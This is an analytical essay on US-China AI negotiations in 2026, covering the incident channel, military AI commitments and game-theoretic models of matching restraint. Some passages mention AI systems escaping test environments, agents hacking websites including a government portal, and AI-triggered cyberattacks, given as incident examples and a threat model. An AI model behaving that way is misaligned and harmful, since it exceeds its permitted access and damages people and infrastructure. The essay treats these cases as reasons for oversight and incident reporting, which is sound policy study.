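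At trade talks on September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a system of alerts for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战*. China's commerce ministry called an exchange at the talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade mechanism, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported. AI came up alongside tariffs, which could make it easier to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other.

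Xi then visited Washington, and each government published its own list of results. CCTV's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) contains the Chinese list, and Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the American one.

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
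| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Uses "artificial intelligence" throughout |

The commitments are almost identical, and their different names don't seem to reflect a difference in scope. Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI of every kind, and on September 29 he ordered the federal government to do the same, according to CCTV. Researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people, and a channel limited to such systems would have nothing to report yet. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, and it neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed to the change in terminology.

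The two governments disagree more about where the dialogue should lead. Kratsios wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone, and repeated that the UN should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. They can keep talking without settling this disagreement, but it would come up as soon as someone proposed a rule.

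### What would the incident channel do?

Neither government has said what would count as an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger.

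On Triolo's account, the two governments would need to build the channel in stages:

1. Each makes its large AI companies report serious incidents to it.
2. The two agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.
3. Each appoints technical staff to send and receive the warnings.

The first stage would give companies a new legal duty only to report accidents, so the channel isn't itself a restraint, but it might make one easier to agree on. If Chinese officials learned through it that an American model had escaped its test environment, and American officials reported the same about a Chinese model a month later, each side would have better grounds for believing that the other took the danger seriously.

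It is unclear whether the channel is running yet. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV in the autumn that he understood it already was. In November, Bessent was still describing it as something the two countries were establishing, according to Sputnik.

### What happened in November?

Shortly before Trump returned to China, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, keep human judgment in command, and let the two sides warn each other of serious incidents and share good practice in testing advanced models. He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Sharing good practice would be useful, but it would not oblige either government to require tests.

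Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent had said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, so the leaders' conversation may have been the promised November round. Officials may also have held a separate session, but neither government seems to have published an agenda or a report from one.

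The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but he described the agreement in two ways (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

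These rules are very different. Suppose a general orders an attack on a port and sends 200 drones that choose their own targets. The attack satisfies the second rule because a person launched it, but it breaks the first because nobody is involved in choosing what to hit. The second rule would hardly constrain either army, since generals don't want software to start battles. It would also allow the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September.

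Even the first rule might not prevent a serious mistake. CCTV described a CNN report that an American military chatbot had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship, but an officer prevented the mistake when he or she rechecked the intelligence and found that an analyst had used AI to produce it. Boarding the ship would have broken neither rule, because people were involved throughout.

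No written statement from the talks includes the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the Lima statement, at least until the two governments publish an agreed text.

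Trump also announced on November 20 that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details about their scope or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement is still a notable change from September, when he said a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. KJZZ links the timing to a growing number of technology outages in the United States, after which Trump replaced his cyber director. If the outages did change his mind, American reluctance may depend more on events at home than on what China offers.

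### Has either state offered to stop if the other does?

In a real conditional offer, a state would say what it will do, how far it will go and what its rival must do in return. Neither government appears to have made such an offer about building or releasing frontier models.

Trump has come closest to offering mutual restraint. After the Shenzhen summit, he told Fox News that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, according to the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). He added that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He was willing to negotiate within that limit, but he did not name anything that American companies would stop doing if Chinese companies stopped too.

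American officials more often cite China's conduct as a reason not to act. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. Trump made a similar argument when he rejected a slowdown in September 2026.

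If this were the only objection, the natural reply would be to offer a pause that begins when China's does and ends if China cheats. The United States would lose little by offering this, since it would owe nothing if China refused and could make verification a condition.

The more likely explanation for its silence is that the administration wants to keep the American lead. "We must stay ahead," Bessent told CNBC. He argued that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. A pause by both countries would address Vance's worry but not Bessent's, because attackers could still use existing Chinese models.

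The Chinese version of the argument comes mainly from scholars. Li Yan's *習近平訪美* (2026), an article for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, describes AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stopped. Li directs a technology institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's security ministry. Li writes that neither side wants to pause alone because each fears losing the initiative in computing, military AI and industrial standards.

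Li then asks whether the two countries can control the pace of development together, and suggests that they agree on red lines for dangerous behaviour. A matching condition could serve both purposes. Someone in Li's position probably wouldn't publish Li's suggestions if Beijing found them unacceptable, but an opinion article doesn't commit the government to anything. Li also quotes Foreign Minister Wang Yi as saying that China wants to fit the brakes before setting off, though Wang didn't say that China would hold back if the United States had already gone ahead.

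### Why is there no limit on building or releasing models?

Both governments have endorsed general principles for AI, including at the UN in 2024. They have agreed to talk and to warn each other of accidents, and they have said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. None of these commitments limits how much computing power a company may use to train a model, or requires the company to test the model or withhold its weights.

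Bessent's interview suggests that both governments may have accepted these measures because they don't change who is ahead in AI. He said that human involvement in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition", and treated the race for better AI as a separate matter. The nuclear statement and the incident channel don't affect that race either. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, similarly thinks that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If this explanation is right, the existing agreements are weak evidence of what either state would accept on computing power or open weights, where a limit would almost certainly change its position in the race.

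A more hopeful explanation is that governments begin with the easy subjects. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly they communicated. The hotline did not limit any weapons, but less than two months later the two governments and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

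The 1963 nuclear test ban gives the hopeful view only limited support. The United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over nuclear tests for years before they signed it, whereas the United States and China have barely begun to discuss limits on frontier AI. Each side could also detect most of the banned explosions from outside the other's territory, while a cap on training runs would be much harder to check.

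## Would a matching condition set one floor or several?

In November 2026 Bessent said he wanted relations with China to rest on "balance and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He meant the relationship in general, but the two words suggest different rules for AI. Reciprocity could mean that each state copies the other's limits one by one, while balance could mean that their limits are equal in total. These rules would produce different results because the two governments are reluctant about different things.

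### Three ways to word the promise

Suppose states A and B negotiate over three kinds of restraint, each scored from 0 to 4. A would accept at most 3 on the first kind, 1 on the second and 2 on the third, written (3, 1, 2). B would accept at most (1, 3, 2). Aₖ and Bₖ denote these maximums for kind k.

If they match issue by issue, the floor on each kind is the lower of the two offers:

fₖ = min(Aₖ, Bₖ).

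This gives (1, 1, 2). State B sets the floor on the first kind and state A sets it on the second, and nobody has to decide which state is more reluctant overall.

They could instead match on a total score, with a weight wₖ for the importance of each kind. The total that both promises support is

T = min(ΣwₖAₖ, ΣwₖBₖ).

With equal weights, both offers already add up to 6. A can keep (3, 1, 2) and B can keep (1, 3, 2) without either breaking its promise, so they have no common rule on the first two kinds. That might be acceptable for greenhouse gases, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. It works badly for AI, because companies in one country could build what the other country forbids.

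The total also depends on the weights. If the first kind counts double, A has 9 points and B has 7, so B is the laggard. Doubling the second kind instead makes A the laggard by the same margin. Hovi and Sprinz point out that Underdal's law has only one dimension, so anyone who applies it to several must first combine the scores into a single index. Without an agreed index, the law still applies to each kind separately, but the laggard may differ from one kind to the next.

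In a linked bargain, each state gives way where it is reluctant because the other does the same. Both could then reach (3, 3, 2). A package r can replace the floors f if, for each state,

Σ value of the rival's move from fₖ to rₖ > Σ cost of its own move from fₖ to rₖ.

Here are some invented values for A, when both states go from 1 to 3 on the first two kinds:

| | Value to A of B's extra restraint | Cost to A of its own extra restraint | Net |
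|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| Second kind | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Both together | 10 | 8 | +2 |

A would refuse the increase on the second kind by itself, but it gains from the package. If B's values are the same with the two kinds swapped, B gains too. If A lost 8 instead of 5 from its own restraint on the second kind, the package would leave A worse off by 1, and the floors would stay at (1, 1, 2).

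### Offers that cover several issues

One formula covers all three designs. If cᵢ is the conditional rule that state i submits under the climate mechanism of Heitzig and colleagues, the outcome is the largest set of actions a* for which

aᵢ* ≤ cᵢ(what the others do in a*), for every state i.

The rules can cover any mix of subjects. For example, one country could promise at least $10 billion to a climate fund if another lowers certain tariffs to 10% or less.

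A could therefore make an offer with two parts. If B goes to (3, 3, 2), A will too. Otherwise, A will match B on each kind up to (3, 1, 2). If B makes the equivalent offer, the largest outcome that satisfies both is (3, 3, 2). If B offers only to match issue by issue, the outcome is (1, 1, 2), the same as it would have been without the first part of A's offer. A therefore risks nothing by including that part, if both states keep their promises.

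Conditional offers of this kind have good support in theory. According to the background in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), cooperation can become stable even in the prisoner's dilemma if each player commits to cooperate on condition that the other does. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that a set of conditional promises can be equivalent to one unconditional agreement among all the parties, but that conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct, probably because they bind a party to a more complicated pattern of behaviour.

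The evidence from climate policy is less encouraging. In *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, Underdal, Hovi and colleagues (2012) estimated how far one major emitter's cuts would lower the cost of cutting for the others. The cuts made more agreements possible, but the savings seemed too small to change any government's policy much. Conditional offers might work better on AI, where much of the disadvantage of stopping comes from the rival carrying on. A matched limit removes much of that disadvantage, whereas a European emissions cut only slightly lowers the American cost of cutting.

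The success of a conditional offer may also depend on who gains from it. *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (Helland, Hovi and Sælen, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment with one leader and three followers. Credible promises, and promises that mattered a lot to the followers, could raise contributions, but only when the leader did not take a disproportionate share of the gains. An American offer to freeze computing power at present levels would have this problem because it would preserve the American lead.

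Foreign publics may not respond to conditional offers either. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, by Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, reports three experiments in ten large emitting countries. Only unconditional pledges increased foreign support for ambitious policies. This matters less for Trump and Xi, who could negotiate an agreement without much public support, but a later American president might need Congress's support to keep it.

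### Would the two governments trade?

In the most obvious trade, the United States would accept a common ceiling on training runs and lose much of its lead, while China would accept a limit on open-weight release and its companies would lose their main advantage abroad. In return, Washington would face fewer powerful Chinese models that attackers can download, and Beijing would see American training runs stop growing.

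In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) accepted that most well-known cases of issue linkage involved states trying to extend their bargaining power from one subject to another, but argued that states can also link issues for mutual gain, much as people trade goods they value differently. The dispute over chips and minerals looks more like the use of bargaining power. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Beijing threatened countermeasures in November after new American chip restrictions, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire.

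The two sides can trade for mutual gain only if they discuss the subjects together. In the mathematical model of *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011), each party does best when they settle every issue as one package. But larger packages are harder to negotiate. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) notes that early writers on linkage stressed its higher transaction costs. An agreement on both training runs and open weights would need two sets of definitions, two sets of inspectors and the support of ministries with different interests.

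American and Chinese officials already discuss AI at trade talks, so they could add tariffs to a matching condition. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, studied whether states could use trade to enforce cooperation on problems such as climate change. In theory, linking the two at best gives states a good outcome they could coordinate on, but doesn't ensure that they will. In laboratory experiments, linkage sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. If a tariff deal depended on AI restraint and restraint failed, the tariff deal could fail too, leaving both countries worse off than if they had kept the two issues separate.

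The trade between computing power and open weights looks unlikely for now. Trump values the American lead so much that he would probably need more than a Chinese limit on open release to give it up. A smaller trade might be possible, such as a high ceiling on computing power in return for safety tests before the most capable open models are released.

### Scoring the two governments

These scores use the five-step scale from 0 to 4. A range means that the evidence conflicts or that a state scores differently on different parts of the same subject.

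| Kind of restraint | US, end of 2024 | China, end of 2024 | US, late 2026 | China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute caps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open-weight release | 1 | 0–1 | 0 | 1 |
| Military AI | 3 | 1 | 1–3 | 1 |
| Safety testing | 2 | 1–3 | 2 | 2–3 |
| UN institutions | 1 | 1 | 0–2 | 2 |

China's 2024 score on open weights is a range because its framework warned about flaws in foundation models but said less about open release than later versions did. Its score on testing is a range because it scores 3 on compulsory tests but lower on tests for severe dangers, where it scored 1 in 2024 and now scores 2.

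The American score on military AI ranges from 1, for what the United States would accept jointly, to 3, for the directive that binds its own forces. On the UN, it would score 0 for its statements and 2 for attending the Global Dialogue. Trump's latest statement supports the lower score. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

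Matching issue by issue at these levels would give the following floors:

| Kind of restraint | Floor, end of 2024 | Floor, late 2026 | More reluctant, end of 2024 | More reluctant, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute caps | 0 | 0 | Unclear | US on a common ceiling, China on an equal percentage cut |
| Open-weight release | 0–1 | 0 | China, slightly | China |
| Military AI | 1 | 1 | China | US on joint agreements, China on published rules |
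| Safety testing | 1–2 | 2 | US on compulsion, China on severe dangers | The same, but closer on severe dangers |
| UN institutions | 1 | 0–2 | Neither | US |

China now has the higher score on open weights but is probably still the more reluctant state, because its companies would lose more from a common limit. The scores may also be too low as a guide to a joint agreement. Patell and Guest suggest that an agreement between several countries might make stronger forms of restraint possible than one country could adopt alone.

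### Can the weights change the overall laggard?

Comparing totals requires a single number for each range, which is crude on a scale with unequal steps. 

Taking the midpoint of each range gives these totals, with the US score first:

| Weights | End of 2024 | Lower total | Late 2026 | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five kinds equal | 7 to 4.5 | China | 5 to 6.5 | US |
| Military AI counts three times | 13 to 6.5 | China | 9 to 8.5 | China |
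| UN left out | 6 to 3.5 | China | 4 to 4.5 | US |
| UN and open weights left out | 5 to 3 | China | 4 to 3.5 | China |

China came last overall in 2024 under all of these weightings. The United States could come last only if China got its best score on testing and testing counted for more than twice as much as military AI.

By late 2026, the answer depends on how much weight each criterion gets. Someone who mainly worries about autonomous weapons could call China the laggard, while someone who values the UN could choose the United States. Changing one disputed score would also change the result. If the open-weight scores reflected what each country would give up under a common limit, with 1 for the United States and 0 for China, the equal-weight totals would be 6 for the United States and 5.5 for China, and China would be the laggard again.

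This is a serious problem for a promise to match total restraint, because each government could propose weights that made the other look more reluctant without lying about its own policies. Matching issue by issue avoids the argument over weights, but the two states would still have to agree on what counts as an equal limit on each issue.

### Are the floors really separate?

Matching issue by issue treats each kind of restraint as independent, but a gap in one can undo another. Suppose both countries made safety tests compulsory for closed models but exempted open-weight and military ones, and write the strength of each rule on the same scale. For a danger that could come from any of them,

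protection ≈ min(rule for closed models, rule for open models, rule for military models).

If the rule for closed models scores 3 and there is no rule for open models, the protection is close to 0. Attackers who could not get a dangerous ability from a closed model could download an open one instead.

The formula is too pessimistic when open models are less capable than closed ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Since nearly all up-to-date open language models come from China, strict tests for closed American models might delay the spread of a dangerous ability by roughly that long. Companies could use the time to repair their software.

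A military exemption creates a different gap. Criminals could not download a model that an army kept to itself, but the model could still escape a test environment or attack the wrong computers. A government could also avoid a cap on computing power by classifying a large data centre as military.

Caps also depend on other rules. Finke points out that developers under a cap could still make progress with better data and algorithms. Two detailed proposals therefore combine a limit on training with other measures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting research, monitoring chip production and use, and consolidating chips to make them easier to watch. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar combination. Two states that agreed only on the cap would get less from it than its score suggests.

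The UN's role is more independent, because an advisory panel can write its reports regardless of what companies release. A matching condition would therefore set five floors on paper, but those for testing, open weights and military AI would affect one another. In late 2026, a floor of 2 on testing would offer less protection than it appears to, because the floor on open weights is 0.

This dependence is a reason to negotiate the related kinds together, but doing so can make the agreement harder to enforce. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* finds that linking issues helps states enforce agreements when the issues are separate or can substitute for each other, but hinders enforcement when they are complements, meaning that each is worth more alongside the other.

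Suppose that rules on testing and open weights are worth 10 to a state together but only 2 each alone, that breaking either rule gains the state 6, and that it loses the benefits of any rule it breaks. A state that breaks one rule gains 6 but loses 8, so it complies. A state that breaks both gains 12 and loses only 10, so a government that considers the rules together will cheat. If independent agencies were each responsible for one rule and expected the other rule to hold, each would compare a gain of 6 with a loss of 8 and comply. The paper suggests this kind of delegation, but neither Trump nor the Chinese Communist Party seems likely to give agencies that much independence.

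### What happens when one side changes its mind?

The reversion point is what applies if the parties fail to agree. The United States and China have no common rule on building or releasing frontier models, so without an agreement each decides for itself. Underdal's law assumes this situation, in which the reluctant state can limit any agreement to what it will accept.

Once both states have accepted a rule that they can change only by joint consent, the keener state, rather than the more reluctant one, decides whether the rule can be weakened. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the economic sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions, but once they were in place, no single member could lift them. Similarly, at a European conference in 1996 and 1997, Britain led a group of governments seeking to limit the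 powers of the European Court of Justice. Their plan was less ambitious than keeping the existing rules, and it failed because treaty amendments needed every government's consent.

A matching promise gives no such protection. Suppose the floor is 2, and then A's government changes and will accept only 0:

- Under a treaty that needs both states' consent to change, the rule stays at 2.
- Under a matching condition, the floor becomes min(0, B's offer), which is 0.

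Heitzig and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage for climate policy. A country in a recession could reduce its offer, and the other countries' obligations would adjust without new laws. The same flexibility would make AI restraint fragile. If the two states had matched Biden's reporting rules, Trump's revocation of them in January 2025 would have released China as well.

A treaty protects a rule only as long as states stay in it. Finke surveyed arms and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None set out conditions for ending the whole treaty, and most of their exit provisions cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the treaty's nature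 implies such a right. But the law may not stop a determined government. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons even though the UN does not recognise its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

Finke recommends that a limit on AI training allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The notice would give the other parties time to respond if, for example, a country outside the agreement started building a data centre large enough to compete with them.

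Finke also recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. When that period ends, the reluctant state would regain control over the limit if renewing it required both states to agree, while the keener state would keep control if relaxing it required both to agree.

A modest treaty may therefore be worth more than an ambitious matching promise. *Modesty May Pay!* (Finus and Maus, 2008) shows in a model of environmental agreements that lower targets can attract more members and produce more successful treaties, though they can't achieve the best possible outcome. Since the United States and China are both indispensable here, the main benefit of modest terms would be getting the second country to sign.

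### Where the law predicts badly

The law can predict too little restraint if the keener state can compensate the reluctant one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and an agreement mainly limits the United States. China might get access to the previous generation of American models, or a share of the economic benefits. China has also threatened war in this scenario, so compensation is not the only pressure.

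In return for restraint, China would probably most want access to better chips. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy and that China had ordered few of them, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Offering a few more H200s might therefore not secure much restraint. Better chips would be a stronger incentive, but they would also help China pull ahead if the agreement collapsed, so the United States would be giving up what it most wants to withhold.

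Willing states can sometimes act without a reluctant one. *The Club Approach* (Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues, 2017) uses simulations to study when a small group of countries could start a climate club that later grows. This approach helps little when there are only two leading states and both are indispensable.

The order of proposals can also matter. Suppose both governments prefer either a common ceiling or an equal percentage cut to no limit, but China prefers the ceiling and the United States prefers the cut. If they decide on the ceiling first, the United States can reject it, knowing that China will then accept the cut. If they decide on the cut first, China can reject it and get the ceiling. Hovi and Sprinz show that a voting order can produce the more ambitious of two proposals in this way, as long as neither side can credibly insist on a final offer.

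Fear of the rival's gains can lower the level of restraint instead. Suppose that each state subtracts part of the rival's gain from its own:

satisfaction = own gain − s × rival's gain.

Suppose an agreement gives A a gain of 2 and B a gain of 6. If s is 0, as Underdal assumed, both sign. If s is 0.5, A's satisfaction is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so A refuses an agreement that would make it safer. If B transferred 2 to A, both would gain 4 and both would sign. States that weigh gains this way need equal gains more than large ones, which is another reason the choice between a ceiling and a percentage cut matters.

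Even states that don't resent each other's gains may fear secret cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that both pause development while their computing power keeps growing. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, because it learns less from the leader as it gets closer. After two years, with far more computing power, it would need only 5.74 months. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so deterring the follower requires more monitoring.

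In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to sustain the agreement becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so a pause would be harder to sustain if China closed the gap in chips. These figures are not forecasts, because they depend on assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario. But in the model, two states could both want the same pause and still be unable to keep it. It is also stable for both states to race, much as it is for neither to show any restraint when each promises only to match the other.

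A shared interest in avoiding accidents can raise restraint above the matched floor. A state that fears its own companies' models may restrain them whatever its rival does, so

what a state does = max(what it would do anyway, what the matching promise requires).

Washington did not wait for China to restrain a company of its own before intervening over Anthropic's models in June 2026. Both governments have reason to prevent AI agents from attacking infrastructure or helping someone make a biological weapon. Daily Sabah lists both dangers among the two countries' concerns, and notes that OpenAI's agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal.

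But a matching condition could weaken this independent motive. Heitzig and colleagues warn that countries already acting unconditionally may be at a disadvantage, because they have less left to offer. A government that would have required safety tests anyway might therefore delay them until it could get something in return. During the delay, both countries could have less testing than they would without a matching condition.
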